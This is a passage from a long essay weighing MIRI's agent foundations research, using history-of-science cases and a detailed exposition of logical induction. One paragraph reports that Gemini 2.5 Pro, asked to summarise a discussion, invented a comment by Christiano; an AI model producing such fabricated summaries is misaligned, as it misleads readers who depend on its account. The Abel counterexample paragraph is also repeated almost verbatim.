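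The journal's money comes mainly from AI safety funders, with the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paying for the first year and the Survival and Flourishing Fund giving further support. NTT Research also helped in kind. The journal therefore isn't evidence that mathematics departments or public science agencies would pay for this research. Alignment as a whole may also be moving away from open-ended questions towards concrete problems, such as safety standards that auditors can check. The *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, which brought together more than 200 people in March, reflected this shift.

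Mathematicians are also limited as judges. They can find a mistake in a proof, but as the anonymous critic who replied to Altair argued, a correct proof doesn't show that the mathematics fits AI. The critic added that most pure mathematics never finds a practical use, and that people overestimate how often it does because they hear about the exceptions. aysja answered that most experiments produce nothing useful either, and that the successes of abstract thinking have been extremely valuable.

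Someone therefore still has to judge whether a correct theorem matters for AI. The Alignment Journal requires a paper to be the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers. This is sensible, but it relies on the alignment field to judge relevance, and the critics doubt that field's judgement.

Philosophers would be natural judges for many of Dai's problems, but finding a venue for speculative philosophy is harder. In a comment on *An Alignment Journal*, a reader asked whether the new journal would accept philosophy that even its author considered unsettled. One of the founders replied that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new technical journal, but that there was no point in starting one that excluded the work that mattered, and asked for examples of good papers. The journal now welcomes moral philosophy but rejects essays without a strong technical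 or conceptual contribution. Half-formed ideas of the kind MIRI wanted to protect would still be hard to publish there.

### Leaving the explanation to someone else

Researchers could also keep working in their own terms while other people translate their work. In the 2023 discussion, MacDermott proposed a version of this called "Reverse MATS", named after MATS, a programme in which senior alignment researchers train newcomers. A junior person who knew the alignment literature would assist an experienced researcher in another field, such as information theory, and together they would look for a connection between their subjects.

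MacDermott thought the junior partner could prevent mistakes that waste a lot of work. For example, people in alignment often discuss how a trained model's goal may differ from the signal used to train it, but a busy expert from another field could miss this and build a research plan that fails because of it. Ammann doubted that junior mentors should be central and preferred workshops and personal contacts. She had also seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agents that had little to do with AI risk.

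Peer review gives a rough idea of what translation costs. The Alignment Journal intends to pay reviewers, one of whom writes a second abstract for each accepted paper, describing its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who would benefit from reading it. The journal's founders thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers. A typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so review adds 1.5% to 6%, which donors pay. Authors don't have to endorse the second abstract, and can withdraw the paper if they find it unacceptable. This partly answers MIRI's worry about translating ideas too early, because authors can keep their own terms while someone else relates the work to what outsiders know.

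But a reviewer starts with a finished paper, while a translator who starts with notes and conversations has to keep asking the original researchers what they mean, which uses up the time MIRI was trying to save. Anna Salamon's guess that MIRI already put about half its research effort into clarity suggests that the real figure is far more than 6%. Researchers who hand over the writing may also miss flaws they would have found by doing it themselves. A translator might find those flaws instead, provided the researchers are willing to believe that the idea is at fault and not the translator.

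Translators' careers also suffer, because academic careers depend mainly on new results. The Alignment Journal should help by publishing good translation and synthesis without requiring strict novelty, but goodwill alone may not be enough to keep such a journal running. Distill, a machine-learning journal devoted to clear explanation, stopped publishing in 2021 after its volunteer editors burned out, and ILIAD treated it as both an inspiration and a warning.

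With AI, translation may take much less work. The Alignment Journal is watching whether AI-assisted reading and writing will change what a paper looks like. Someone who understands the original will still need to check the result. When a participant in the discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise it, the summary included a comment by Christiano that didn't exist. That model is now old, but a reader who needs a translation would struggle to notice such an error in any summary.

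A translator also needs access to the work, which MIRI's secrecy policy denied to almost everyone outside the organization. Even when the work is public, a funder who can't understand it must decide whether it is worth translating. MacDermott's proposal reduces the risk, because an experienced researcher can spend a few months working with an assistant and stop if they find no connection.

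## What the history of science supports

MIRI plans to explain its ideas later, partly because of how it reads history. In its 2018 update, MIRI said that small communities regularly clear up confused subjects, and that the clarified ideas can then spread rapidly. Its main example was Faraday's notebooks, which contained hundreds of pages of intuitions that Maxwell later expressed "in three lines". MIRI also mentioned Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus long before anyone could teach it as a simple method, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who rebuilt the foundations of calculus in the 1820s.

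### What Faraday published

In 1831 Faraday wound two separate coils of wire around an iron ring. He passed a current through one and connected the other to a galvanometer, whose needle moves when a current flows. The needle didn't respond to a steady current in the first coil, but it jumped whenever he switched the current on or off. Faraday explained this using "lines of force", the curves that iron filings form around a magnet. A circuit gains a voltage when lines of force cut across it, in proportion to how fast they cut it. Moving a magnet through a coil twice as fast should therefore double the voltage.

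Anyone with wire, iron and a galvanometer could test this, and people did so almost at once. Faraday presented his results to the Royal Society on 24 November 1831 and described them in a letter to a colleague in Paris, who announced them there on 26 December. Leopoldo Nobili and Vincenzo Antinori, in Florence, read about the announcement in a newspaper and wrote up their own version in January, before Faraday's paper was in print. A London magazine then gave them too much of the credit. Faraday wrote to William Jerdan on 27 March 1832, insisting that the experiments were his own and that the two Italians had "repeated & studied" them. On 26 April he wrote to James David Forbes that people in Vienna had succeeded too.

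Faraday kept a laboratory diary, but nobody published it until the 1930s. Maxwell learned about electricity from Faraday's published papers. Longair (2015), in *'…a paper …I hold to be great guns'*, quotes Maxwell's resolution to read no mathematics on the subject until he had read all of Faraday's papers.

MIRI is right that Faraday couldn't put his ideas into mathematics. But other people had begun to do this before Maxwell. Franz Neumann turned the law of induction into a formula in 1845. In modern notation it is

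*V* = −dΦ/d*t*

where *V* is the voltage and Φ measures how many lines of force pass through the circuit. The voltage equals the rate at which that number changes, and the minus sign gives its direction.

Faraday, MIRI's leading example of a scientist who could wait for a translator, also wanted to understand outsiders and be understood by them. After reading Maxwell's first paper on lines of force, he admitted to Maxwell in a letter of 25 March 1857 that so much mathematics had almost frightened him, and that he was surprised how well the subject stood up to it. In a letter of 13 November 1857, he asked whether mathematicians could also state their conclusions in ordinary language, "translating them out of their hieroglyphics", so that experimenters could work on them.

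Faraday's colleagues were slower to see the point of his theory than of his experiments, which they could repeat without accepting that lines of force were the right way to think about the results. When he suggested in 1846 that light might be a disturbance travelling along lines of force, he met considerable scepticism.

### What Maxwell added and Heaviside simplified

Besides condensing Faraday's work, Maxwell fixed a gap in the existing law connecting currents with magnetism. Textbooks now illustrate the gap with a capacitor, a pair of metal plates separated by an insulator. While a capacitor charges, current flows along the wire but none crosses between the plates. Under this law, the magnetic field around a loop depends on the current passing through any surface stretched across the loop. Current passes through a flat surface that cuts the wire, so the law predicts a magnetic field,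 but no current passes through a surface that bulges out between the plates, so the law also predicts no field around the same loop. Maxwell's equations remove the contradiction by treating the changing electric field between the plates as a kind of current.

Maxwell reached this extra term by a stranger route, imagining space filled with spinning vortices, with tiny idle wheels between them that an electric field could push slightly out of place. He called the model "awkward" and dropped it in his 1865 paper, but kept the term. With it, a changing electric field produces a magnetic field. Because a changing magnetic field also produces an electric one, a disturbance can travel through empty space. Its speed depends only on quantities that Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had already measured with electrical apparatus, and their figures gave 310,740 kilometres per second. Léon Foucault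 had measured the speed of light at 298,000. The two numbers came from unrelated experiments and differed by only 4%, which gave sceptics a reason to take the theory seriously as soon as Maxwell published it.

Maxwell's 1865 paper contained 20 equations in 20 variables. Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught former telegraph operator, produced the compact version in 1884. Historians disagree about how much he did. Longair thinks that Maxwell's version needed only the simplest changes. Hunt's *Oliver Heaviside* (2012) describes how Heaviside laboriously replaced the quantities at the centre of Maxwell's theory with the electric and magnetic fields themselves. Heaviside said he hadn't really understood the theory until he rewrote it, and that afterwards he did more in a week than in all the previous years.

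The clarified ideas also spread slowly. Rautio (2016), in *Summary of Twenty-Three Years*, counts only three people who gave serious attention to Maxwell's 1873 treatise: Heaviside, Oliver Lodge and George Francis FitzGerald. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Why is Maxwell's Theory so hard to understand?*, partly blamed Maxwell's modesty. He also thought that physicists used to tangible objects found it hard to accept fields as basic. Heaviside's four equations stated the theory clearly but attracted little notice in their first four years in print. Physicists generally accepted the theory only around 1888, when Heinrich Hertz convinced them by experiment. He used electric sparks to produce waves that crossed a room, reflected and refracted like light, and travelled at its speed.

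Heaviside is better evidence for MIRI than Faraday. He left his job at 24 and worked for more than a decade in his parents' spare room, with almost no scientific contacts. Experts misjudged him badly. In 1887 William Preece, who ran the Post Office's telegraph engineering, blocked a paper in which Heaviside and his brother proposed adding coils to telephone lines to make speech clearer. Preece called the paper worthless, but AT&T and other companies later used the method with great success.

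But Heaviside published constantly. *The Electrician*, a trade weekly, printed his work every few weeks and paid him about £40 a year, until a new editor asked around, found nobody who read the series, and cancelled it. Because Heaviside had also published in another journal, Lodge found his articles there in 1888 while looking for a theory to explain his own experiments, and could praise them in public. Isolation also lost Heaviside the credit for one of his best results, a formula for how energy flows through a field. He had little access to journals, and learned more than a year later that John Henry Poynting had published it first.

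### Calculus worked before anyone could justify it

Archimedes fits MIRI's account less well than Heaviside does. He proved that a region bounded by a parabola and a straight line has 4/3 the area of a certain triangle inside it. He filled the gaps around the triangle with smaller triangles, each round adding a quarter as much area as the last, and showed that any total other than 4/3 leads to a contradiction. Greek mathematicians could check every step of the proof but couldn't see from it how he had guessed the answer. He explained that in a separate work, *The Method*, which the inventors of modern calculus didn't have because it was lost for centuries, until a scholar recognised a copy in 1906.

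Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz had the opposite problem, because their methods gave right answers but their reasons were poor. To find how steeply the curve *y* = *x*² rises at *x* = 3, we can increase *x* by a small amount *o* and divide the change in height by *o*:

((3 + *o*)² − 9)/*o* = 6 + *o*

A seventeenth-century mathematician then dropped the leftover *o* and gave the answer 6. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley pointed out that this is contradictory, because dividing by *o* requires it not to be zero, while dropping it requires it to be zero.

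Berkeley was right, but mathematicians kept using calculus. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues used it to calculate that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun in the middle of the following April, give or take a month. It did so on 13 March. Cauchy's textbook removed most of the confusion in 1821, more than 150 years after Newton's first work on calculus. In his approach *o* never becomes zero. The slope is 6 because 6 + *o* can be made as close to 6 as we like by making *o* small enough.

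At first sight, this favours building first and clarifying later. But the old vagueness did less harm when mathematicians worked with simple curves than when they began adding up infinitely many waves, as Joseph Fourier did in his theory of heat. Cauchy's own textbook contained a theorem saying that if infinitely many unbroken curves add up to a definite total everywhere, the total is also unbroken. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel gave a counterexample:

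sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − …

In 1821, Cauchy claimed that a convergent sum of continuous functions is always continuous. In 1826, Niels Henrik Abel, a 24-year-old Norwegian, gave a counterexample, the series sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − …. Each term is smooth, but the sum climbs steadily to *π*/2 as *x* approaches *π* and then drops suddenly to −*π*/2. Cauchy had done the most to clarify analysis but was still confused about part of it, and Abel could show him where because Cauchy had published a precise claim.

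MIRI could also answer that Newton had already done a great deal of deconfusion by giving people a usable idea of a rate of change. On this view, alignment researchers need an advance like Newton's, but they don't need to wait for the rigor that Cauchy later added. This seems fair, but it makes the example much less useful, because almost any advance then counts as deconfusion. Eighteenth-century mathematicians could also check their answers against astronomical observations, and a wrong prediction about a comet hurt nobody. The history of calculus supports building on shaky concepts when mistakes show up early and do little harm, and MIRI doubts that this will be true of powerful AI.

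### Engines, computers and telephones

Steam engines are the standard example of practice before theory. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first real theory of their efficiency until 1824. Meanwhile, engineers improved them by trial and comparison. From 1811 a monthly report in Cornwall ranked the mines' engines by how much water they raised per bushel of coal, much like a modern leaderboard, and average performance roughly tripled in about thirty years. Neural networks similarly succeeded at image recognition without a theory of shape.

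Carnot found something the rankings could not reveal. Any engine that runs on the difference between two temperatures has a maximum efficiency, which in modern terms is

1 − *T*c/*T*h

where *T*c and *T*h are the cold and hot temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the limit is about 21%. Raising the steam to 200°C lifts it to 38%. Cornish engineers already knew from experience that high-pressure steam saved coal, but they had no way to calculate how much improvement was possible. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to design an engine using Carnot's ideas.

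Carnot's book was short and largely free of mathematics, and hardly anyone paid attention to it. Émile Clapeyron restated the argument in equations ten years later, and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, learned of Carnot's ideas from Clapeyron's version. Thomson looked for the original in the bookshops of Paris in 1845 but couldn't find a copy. This history is perhaps the best case for leaving the explanation to someone else. Carnot had reasoned as if heat were an indestructible fluid. Rudolf Clausius and Thomson corrected this around 1850, and the efficiency limit still held.

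The theory of computers came before the machines themselves. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that could carry out any calculation a person could do by following rules, and proved that it could not answer some questions. A modern version of his argument resembles the theorem discussed earlier, about a program that forecasts whether it will press a button. Suppose a checker program could always determine whether another program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no such checker can exist.

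Turing's paper is a poor precedent for ignoring an audience. He was answering a question that David Hilbert, perhaps the most famous mathematician alive, had put to the field. Alonzo Church independently reached the same conclusion in 1936 by a different method, so logicians could compare the two. It is also unclear how much engineers needed the theory, since Konrad Zuse finished a programmable computer in Berlin in 1941 without having read Turing. The first computer to run a program from its own electronic memory followed in Manchester in 1948.

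Claude Shannon's theory of communication, also from 1948, came partway through the development of the technology, when telephones were already seventy years old. Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information almost without error. For a telephone line with a 3,000-hertz range of frequencies and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, the rate is 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 30,000 bits per second. He showed that codes approaching this limit exist but gave no practical way to build them, and engineers first came close to the limit in 1993. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to give AI a target of this kind. But Shannon worked for a telephone company, published in its journal, and became famous so quickly that in 1956 he warned other fields against adopting his theory because it was fashionable.

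### The programmes that came to nothing

Either side could easily find support among these cases. MIRI can cite Turing and Heaviside, and its critics can cite steam engines. Both would be choosing from a list of successes, because people rarely write about research that went nowhere.

Breakthroughs by isolated groups don't show how often isolation works unless we also know how many such groups existed. Suppose historians can name ten such breakthroughs. If there were only 50 isolated groups, isolation worked one time in five, which would be very good. If there were 5,000, it worked one time in 500.

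One failure of isolated research is well documented because the researcher, Arthur Eddington, was already famous. He was a leading astronomer who in 1919 had helped to confirm Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. From 1929 until his death in 1944, he tried to derive the laws and constants of physics from pure thought. *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything* (Kragh, 2015) reports that 70% of the references in his 14 papers on the theory were to his own work, compared with an average of about 10% for physics papers.

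Eddington's main target was a number that measures the strength of the electric force. Its inverse, he calculated, had to be exactly

16 + ½ × 16 × (16 − 1) = 136

Experiments kept giving a figure close to 137. Eddington first said that he couldn't believe the fault lay with the theory, then found a reason to add 1 to his result. The modern value, about 137.036, isn't a whole number. He also calculated how fast the universe is expanding and got 528 kilometres per second per megaparsec. He took the close agreement with the accepted measurement as a sign that his approach was sound, but that measurement was wrong. The modern figure is about 70.

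At a conference in 1938, the leading quantum physicists couldn't recognise their own subject in what Eddington presented. Erwin Schrödinger supported him enthusiastically for a while, but later admitted that he couldn't understand an important part of the theory. Near the end of his life, Eddington remarked that people had taken the trouble to understand Einstein and Paul Dirac, and that they would understand him too once they realised they had to. A misunderstood pioneer might say the same thing, so a funder would have learned very little from it. A funder who relied on Eddington's past achievements would have backed him.

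Popular research programmes fail too. In the nineteenth century, Thomson proposed that atoms were vortex rings in the ether, a fluid that physicists believed filled all space. *The Vortex Theory of Atoms* (van der Laan, 2012) found that the idea was very popular in England from about 1870 to 1890, while German scientists virtually ignored it. *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era* (Falconer, 2019) describes how it drew on much the same mathematics as Maxwell's work on fields. In an 1870 address to the British Association, Maxwell praised the vortex atoms and barely mentioned his own theory, so an intelligent listener would probably have preferred the theory that failed.

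A fair sample would therefore have to include isolated and well-connected programmes, with successes and failures in each group. Historians would have to choose the programmes before looking at how they turned out, for instance by taking every grant application to one academy in a given decade. They would need to judge from documents of the time whether outsiders could follow, check and value the work. They would also have to follow each programme for at least fifty years, since Maxwell's theory would have counted as a disappointment in 1880. They should record duplicated work, like Heaviside's energy formula, and how long each useful idea took to reach the people who could use it. Nobody in the dispute about MIRI has offered a study close to this.

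### Uncheckable or only unfashionable?

Several successful pioneers were hard to follow. Maxwell's treatise and Heaviside's symbols put off most readers, and physicists lost years as a result. In each case someone else eventually explained or used the work, but they could do so only because it was in print.

Even more often, people had trouble seeing a new idea's value. Faraday's colleagues doubted his lines of force, and almost nobody wanted Carnot's book. MIRI can fairly conclude that a good idea may fail to interest most experts for decades. Turing and Shannon didn't have this problem, so a good idea doesn't have to be unpopular at first either.

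Other people could check the work of nearly all the pioneers. Strangers repeated Faraday's experiments within weeks, Maxwell's theory gave a value for the speed of light that could be compared with measurements, and any competent logician could go through Turing's proof. Early calculus came closest to an exception, because its users couldn't defend their reasoning, but they could check its answers. Eddington's numbers were also checkable, but the checks didn't correct his errors because when they failed, he adjusted the theory or blamed the measurements.

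This comparison has the same selection problem. We call a pioneer successful only after somebody has confirmed the work, so any list of successes will favour ideas that people could check, and these cases can't show that uncheckable research always fails. But Faraday, whose notebooks MIRI compared to its own unfinished research, is a precedent for pursuing an unfashionable idea while publishing results that strangers can test.

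## Can progress be judged without experiments? The example of logical induction

Other people could test Faraday's ideas with some wire and a magnet. Logical induction, MIRI's best-known deconfusion result, is a theorem about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and it involved no experiments. Anyone with the right training can check the proof, but it is harder to judge whether the theorem brought anyone closer to aligning an AI.

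### Doubt about settled facts

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use the example of a computer running a known program to separate doubt about the world from doubt about mathematics. We might be unsure what the computer will print because the program's input came from a coin toss we didn't see, or because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't done the calculation. We have to look at the coin to find out how it landed, but we can work out the digit just by thinking for longer.

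Probability theory works well for the coin but not for the digit. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. In formal logic, every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. Anyone who follows the rule must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the rules require a probability of 0, so in neither case do they permit the sensible answer of about 10%.

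Mathematicians call probabilities coherent if every provable statement gets probability 1 and, when two statements can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. No computer program can calculate coherent probabilities, which Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) describe in *Inductive Coherence* as what a reasoner would arrive at after thinking forever.

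One repair is to let a program revise its probabilities over time and require only that they become coherent in the end. Abram Demski described a program like this in 2012. This requirement is too weak to make the earlier probabilities useful, because a program could meet it while giving a true statement about a digit of π a probability of 2% until it finished computing the digit, then switching to 100%.

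### Two halves of an answer

In April 2016 MIRI announced two papers about what a reasoner should believe before the calculation is finished.

*Inductive Coherence* dealt with logical relationships. Exactly one of the ten statements "this digit is a 0", "this digit is a 1" and so on is true, and a reasoner can know that without computing the digit. Its ten probabilities should therefore add up to 1 early on. The paper's main condition covers groups of three statements, and the general case follows from it. If a fast program can list triples φₙ, ψₙ, χₙ, and exactly one statement in each triple is provably true, then

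*M*ₙ(φₙ) + *M*ₙ(ψₙ) + *M*ₙ(χₙ) → 1

where *M*ₙ is the reasoner's probability at stage *n*. The reasoner must learn this pattern even if the proofs about the *n*th triple are far too long to find by stage *n*. However, the condition doesn't say how to divide the probability. A reasoner could give 91% to the digit being a 7 and 1% to each alternative, and the total would still be 100%.

The other paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), is about learning frequencies. It studies the online-learning problem in which results can arrive after unlimited delays, which Soares expected reviewers to find contrived.

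Suppose one distant digit of π settles a single claim, another settles the next ten, another the next hundred, and another the next thousand. Each digit is equally likely to make its whole group true or false, so a forecaster should say 50% every time. But if the group of a thousand turns out true, at least 90% of the 1,111 claims so far are true, and a forecaster who always says "true" looks much better. The next group, of ten thousand, may then be false. The solution was to judge forecasters on a sparse selection of claims, far enough apart that each result arrives before the next prediction counts. This method eventually makes the best possible predictions, but the proven limits on how long that takes are very weak.

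In *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), MIRI said it could now solve each half of the problem separately but still needed one set of methods that solved both. Logical induction solved both five months later.

### A market in mathematical statements

The new idea was to treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. On each day *n* the reasoner posts a price *P*ₙ(φ) for every statement φ, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements. The list on day *n*, written *D*ₙ, might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

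The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader issues an order specifying how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices. A trader is "efficiently computable" if the time it needs to write the order for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem-prover takes until day 100 to prove the statement, the trader has risked the $49.50 it spent over the first 99 days. On day 100 it owns 100 shares worth $1 each, which it bought for $50, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. The trader exploits the market because its possible loss is limited while its profit grows without limit.

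The formal definition values the trader's holdings in every "world", meaning every way of labelling statements true or false that fits what the theorem-prover has proved so far. Let *T*ᵢ(*P*) be the trade on day *i*, including the cash paid or received, and let *W*( ) be the value of a set of holdings in world *W*. The trader exploits the market *P* if the set of values

{ *W*(*T*₁(*P*) + *T*₂(*P*) + … + *T*ₙ(*P*)) : *n* = 1, 2, 3, … and *W* is consistent with *D*ₙ }

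has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a **logical inductor** if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can generate such prices for any theorem-prover of this kind. Each day, the program considers more traders from a list of all the efficiently computable ones. It limits each trader's losses with a budget and combines the traders into one giant trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain almost nothing in any world. If any individual trader could exploit the market, the giant trader could too, and these prices prevent that.

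It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because a statement can refer to its own price. One example is "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly at 50 cents, no price would be stable. The definition therefore requires their orders to change gradually as prices change, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between. This gives the reasoner a stable price to post, although its forecast will still be wrong by at least half, like that of the program with the button.

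### One trader and the late digits of π

Consider a series of claims that certain digits of π are 7s. The digits lie so far out, and the distance grows so quickly, that nobody can compute the *n*th one by day *n*. Suppose that a tenth of them are 7s and that no efficient method can predict which.

If the market prices each new claim at 5 cents, a trader can use a rule that buys a whole share when the price is 6 cents or less, half a share at 7 cents, and nothing at 8 cents or more. To limit its risk, the trader never holds more than one share whose digit is still unknown, and it waits for the theorem-prover to settle that digit before buying again.

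After 1,000 bets the trader has spent $50. About 100 of its shares have paid $1 each, so it is roughly $50 ahead. After 10,000 bets it is about $500 ahead. It may lose a little at the start through bad luck, but its losses stay limited while its profits keep growing.

No efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price of the day's new claim can fall below 6 cents only a finite number of times. A fussier trader that buys at 9.9 cents rules out prices below that in the same way. Other traders profit from prices that are too high, since someone who sells at 15 cents pays out only 10 on average. The only prices that survive all of these traders are ones that settle at 10 cents:

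*P*ₙ(φₙ) → 0.1

When the theorem-prover finally works out a particular digit, the price of that claim moves to $1 or to nothing.

### Why nobody can use it

Garrabrant and colleagues said they didn't intend logical inductors for practical use. The algorithm searches through every efficient trading program by brute force, and it has no way to prioritize questions. MIRI also described the algorithm as theoretical when announcing it.

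The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so a logical inductor's probabilities can be bad on any particular day. It would still be a logical inductor if someone set every price to zero on day 23, or replaced its prices with nonsense for the first billion days.

We also can't calculate how long to wait for a provable statement's price to approach $1. Suppose we could compute, for every provable statement, a day after which its price stays above 90 cents, another for 99 cents, and so on. The price of an unprovable statement always settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then find out whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. But Church and Turing's work in 1936 ruled out any general method for deciding whether a statement is provable.

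Soares valued the result anyway, because MIRI's researchers could now write down a theory where before they had none. The paper compares it with Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can run but whose basic approach is now common in statistics and machine learning. A MIRI researcher made a related argument in a reply that Open Philanthropy published, writing that advanced AI will almost certainly not be built on logic, but that any general AI will face questions it has no time to work out fully.

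### What kind of progress?

Whether this counts as progress on alignment depends on how such research is supposed to help. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that supporters had made four different arguments for it, sometimes without saying which one they meant.

| Case | What the research has to deliver |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that is useful for safety |
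| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about minds and agents, with or without a finished theory |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe advanced AI from the ground up |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to tell roughly what any advanced AI will do |

The incidental case is easy to defend because it claims little. People who make any of the other cases also believe that this is the most important safety research and that alignment is hopeless without it. The prediction case is the most ambitious, since it has to work for every AI, including ones that people build by methods they don't understand. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who argued for it, although some critics wrote as if MIRI did. The alignment researcher John Wentworth did.

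Each case has its critics. Rohin Shah doubts that vague theories help much, because errors build up when people reason from one vague theory to the next, and he expects MIRI's theories to stay vague in this sense. Paul Christiano suspects that good reasoning is messy in its details, in which case there may be no exact theory to find. Daniel Dewey thought that even an exact theory might be impractical to apply. He cited Solomonoff induction as similar work that didn't seem to have been useful for real AI systems.

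Logical induction is arguably an example of deconfusion, though the evidence even for that is mixed. It is far from being a design for a safe AI or a way to predict one.

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that not knowing what would count as a solution had been a major obstacle. Researchers had instead listed properties that a good reasoner should have, and the paper collects 17 of them. We can now ask whether any efficient trader can exploit a given set of prices, which has a definite answer even if it is hard to find. We can also ask how much extra computing a reasoner needs to learn faster. This is good evidence that people became less confused about one topic, but little evidence that the topic matters for AI, since Eddington's questions were exact too.

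A theorem can show people that they must give something up. For example, no computable reasoner can both reach fully consistent beliefs in the end and become certain of a general rule after seeing every example of it, though it seems reasonable to want both. Anyone who hoped for both can learn this from the proof, whatever they think of MIRI. But a proof can't show that a definition is the right one. "Logical Induction" limits each trader's computing time on day *n* to a fixed power of *n*, partly for mathematical convenience, and the same method works with a stricter limit.

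**Links between separate problems.** The authors designed their criterion to satisfy two of the 17 properties: a computer can calculate the prices, and efficient traders can't exploit them. Ten more properties followed. For example, a logical inductor learns accurate beliefs about its own current prices, and it generally trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones. The most impressive part of the result is that one simple rule replaced a long list of desired properties. However, the authors already knew the list when they chose the rule, which makes this weaker evidence of progress.

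MIRI most needed a link between logical induction and decision theory, and there the result was disappointing. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* returns to the agent that must choose between $5 and $10, this time giving it a logical inductor to predict the consequences. The agent isn't guaranteed to learn to take the $10. It sees only the results of what it does, so if it wrongly expects the $10 to turn out badly and never takes it, it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. The other obstacle concerns agents that would sometimes do better to act as if they hadn't yet learned the result of a computation. These failures are useful to know about, but the old problem remains unsolved.

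**Transfer to other people.** Logical induction passes this test fairly well, as Cantor's ideas about infinity did. Someone who can't prove the theorem can still follow the bets on π and see why it is reasonable to say 10% and why it was wrong to demand certainty. But Rice and Manheim wrote in 2022 that no academic discipline had embraced or fully evaluated this kind of research. Popularity wouldn't have settled its value either, as the vortex atom shows.

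The theorem makes no prediction about real systems, but Garrabrant and colleagues suggested an experiment. Researchers could choose a narrow subject, use a limited set of very fast traders, and find approximate prices by gradient descent. They called it an open question whether the resulting program would learn to respect logical patterns, and left it for later. A sceptical machine-learning researcher would probably care more about the answer than about the ten properties.

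### Neither mathematics nor science

Altair has tried to explain why work like this doesn't come with predictions. Scientists usually start with an observation and look for a theory that explains it. Mathematicians prove theorems that don't have to describe anything real. Agent foundations researchers use mathematics to try to understand something real, but they aren't yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair thinks this is one reason many people don't understand the field.

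In Altair's view, AI also reverses the usual order of science. People wrote the learning algorithms, so they already know the underlying rules, and they want to know what those rules will produce. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and creating one to study it could be fatal. Altair thinks current models don't show the behaviour in question, so experiments on them wouldn't help. To Altair, being asked about experiments feels like being asked why nobody has "soldered up a prototype".

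Altair points out that cosmologists worked out a precise theory of the early universe without being able to experiment on it, and that nuclear physicists got their first detonations mostly right. These are weaker precedents than they look, because both groups had observations that could have proved them wrong. Cosmologists can check their theories against what telescopes record, and nuclear physicists had spent years measuring small reactions before they built a bomb.

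The anonymous commenter who wanted theories tested on humans and current AI asked why a theory of agents that applies to neither should apply to the first powerful AI. That system may be only somewhat more capable than the ones before it. The commenter also thought researchers were missing important information about how far the systems we care about behave like agents. People do in some ways and not in others, and no theorem will show how far AI systems do.

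The same commenter observed that an algorithm can count as efficient in theory and still be far too slow to run. They thought complexity theory would be much less interesting if it never showed where its results apply in practice. This complaint applies to logical induction in an extreme form.

Altair would presumably reply to such critics that researchers need the right concepts before they know what to measure. That is plausible for a while, but it gives outsiders no way to tell a theory that isn't ready for testing from one that never will be.

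### Training on the output of random programs

One experiment shows how this kind of theory might be connected to real systems. It starts from Solomonoff induction, the ideal on which Garrabrant and colleagues modelled logical induction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting data by averaging the predictions of every possible computer program, giving more weight to shorter programs.

The average predicts nearly as well as the best program in it. Suppose the best program has a weight of 1/1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰. The average then gives any sequence at least 1/1,024 of the probability that this program gives it. Its total prediction error is therefore at most 10 bits more than the program's, even if the sequence is a billion characters long.

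Nobody can average over every program, but researchers can train an ordinary neural network to predict data generated by many random programs. The network should then learn patterns that are common across the data that computations can produce. Bloem (2025) tested this in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, building on a 2024 study by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues.

Bloem passed random characters through small neural networks with random settings. The output looked like gibberish, but some characters and patterns recurred. Bloem fed some of it back through new random networks to add more structure. Four transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, then learned to predict the next character in about 20 million of these 512-character strings, with no human writing in their training data.

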